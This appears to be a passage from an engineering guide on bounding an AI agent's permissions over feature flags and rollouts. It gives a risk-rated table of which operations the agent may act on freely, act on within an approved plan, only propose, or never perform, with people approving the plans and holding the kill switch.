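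Cloudflare's idea of having people set the boundaries works best for gradual rollouts. A person can approve the steps, the metrics and the limits that stop the rollout once, and the agent can then carry out the plan without asking at each step. ZenML recommends guiding the agent by hand at first and automating more as the team learns what works. The permissions below are a reasonable starting point for a team with a tested set of switches, but a team without one should start by giving the agent read-only access.

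| Operation | Risk | What the agent may do | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read flag states and history | Low | Act freely | Its own read-only account |
| Create a flag | Low | Act freely | The flag starts off and has a new name, a type, an owner and, if temporary, a removal date |
| Turn on a flag for test accounts | Low | Act freely | The code can't move real money, contact customers or change shared data |
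| Roll out reviewed code to customers | Medium | Act within an approved plan | A person sets the steps, metrics and limits, and separate software checks the results |
| Roll out changes to payments, access or stored data | High | Propose | The approver sees the code reviews and a plan for undoing the effects |
| Flip a listed switch to its safe state | Medium | Act during an incident | Access expires after an hour, all agents share a limit of two flips, and the on-call engineer gets an alert |
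| Flip any other switch, including fraud checks and logging | High | Propose | The approver sees what the flip will do, not just "on" or "off" |
| Turn a feature back on after an incident | High | Propose | A person confirms the repair, and the feature returns in stages |
| Link flags or change their type | High | Propose | The owner of each affected flag agrees |
| Archive a flag | High | Propose | The owner agrees and no running program reads the flag |
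| Delete a flag | High | Nothing | A person does it from a separate account |
| Change permissions, approval rules, logs or its own kill switch | High | Nothing, except stop itself | Only people hold the necessary accounts |
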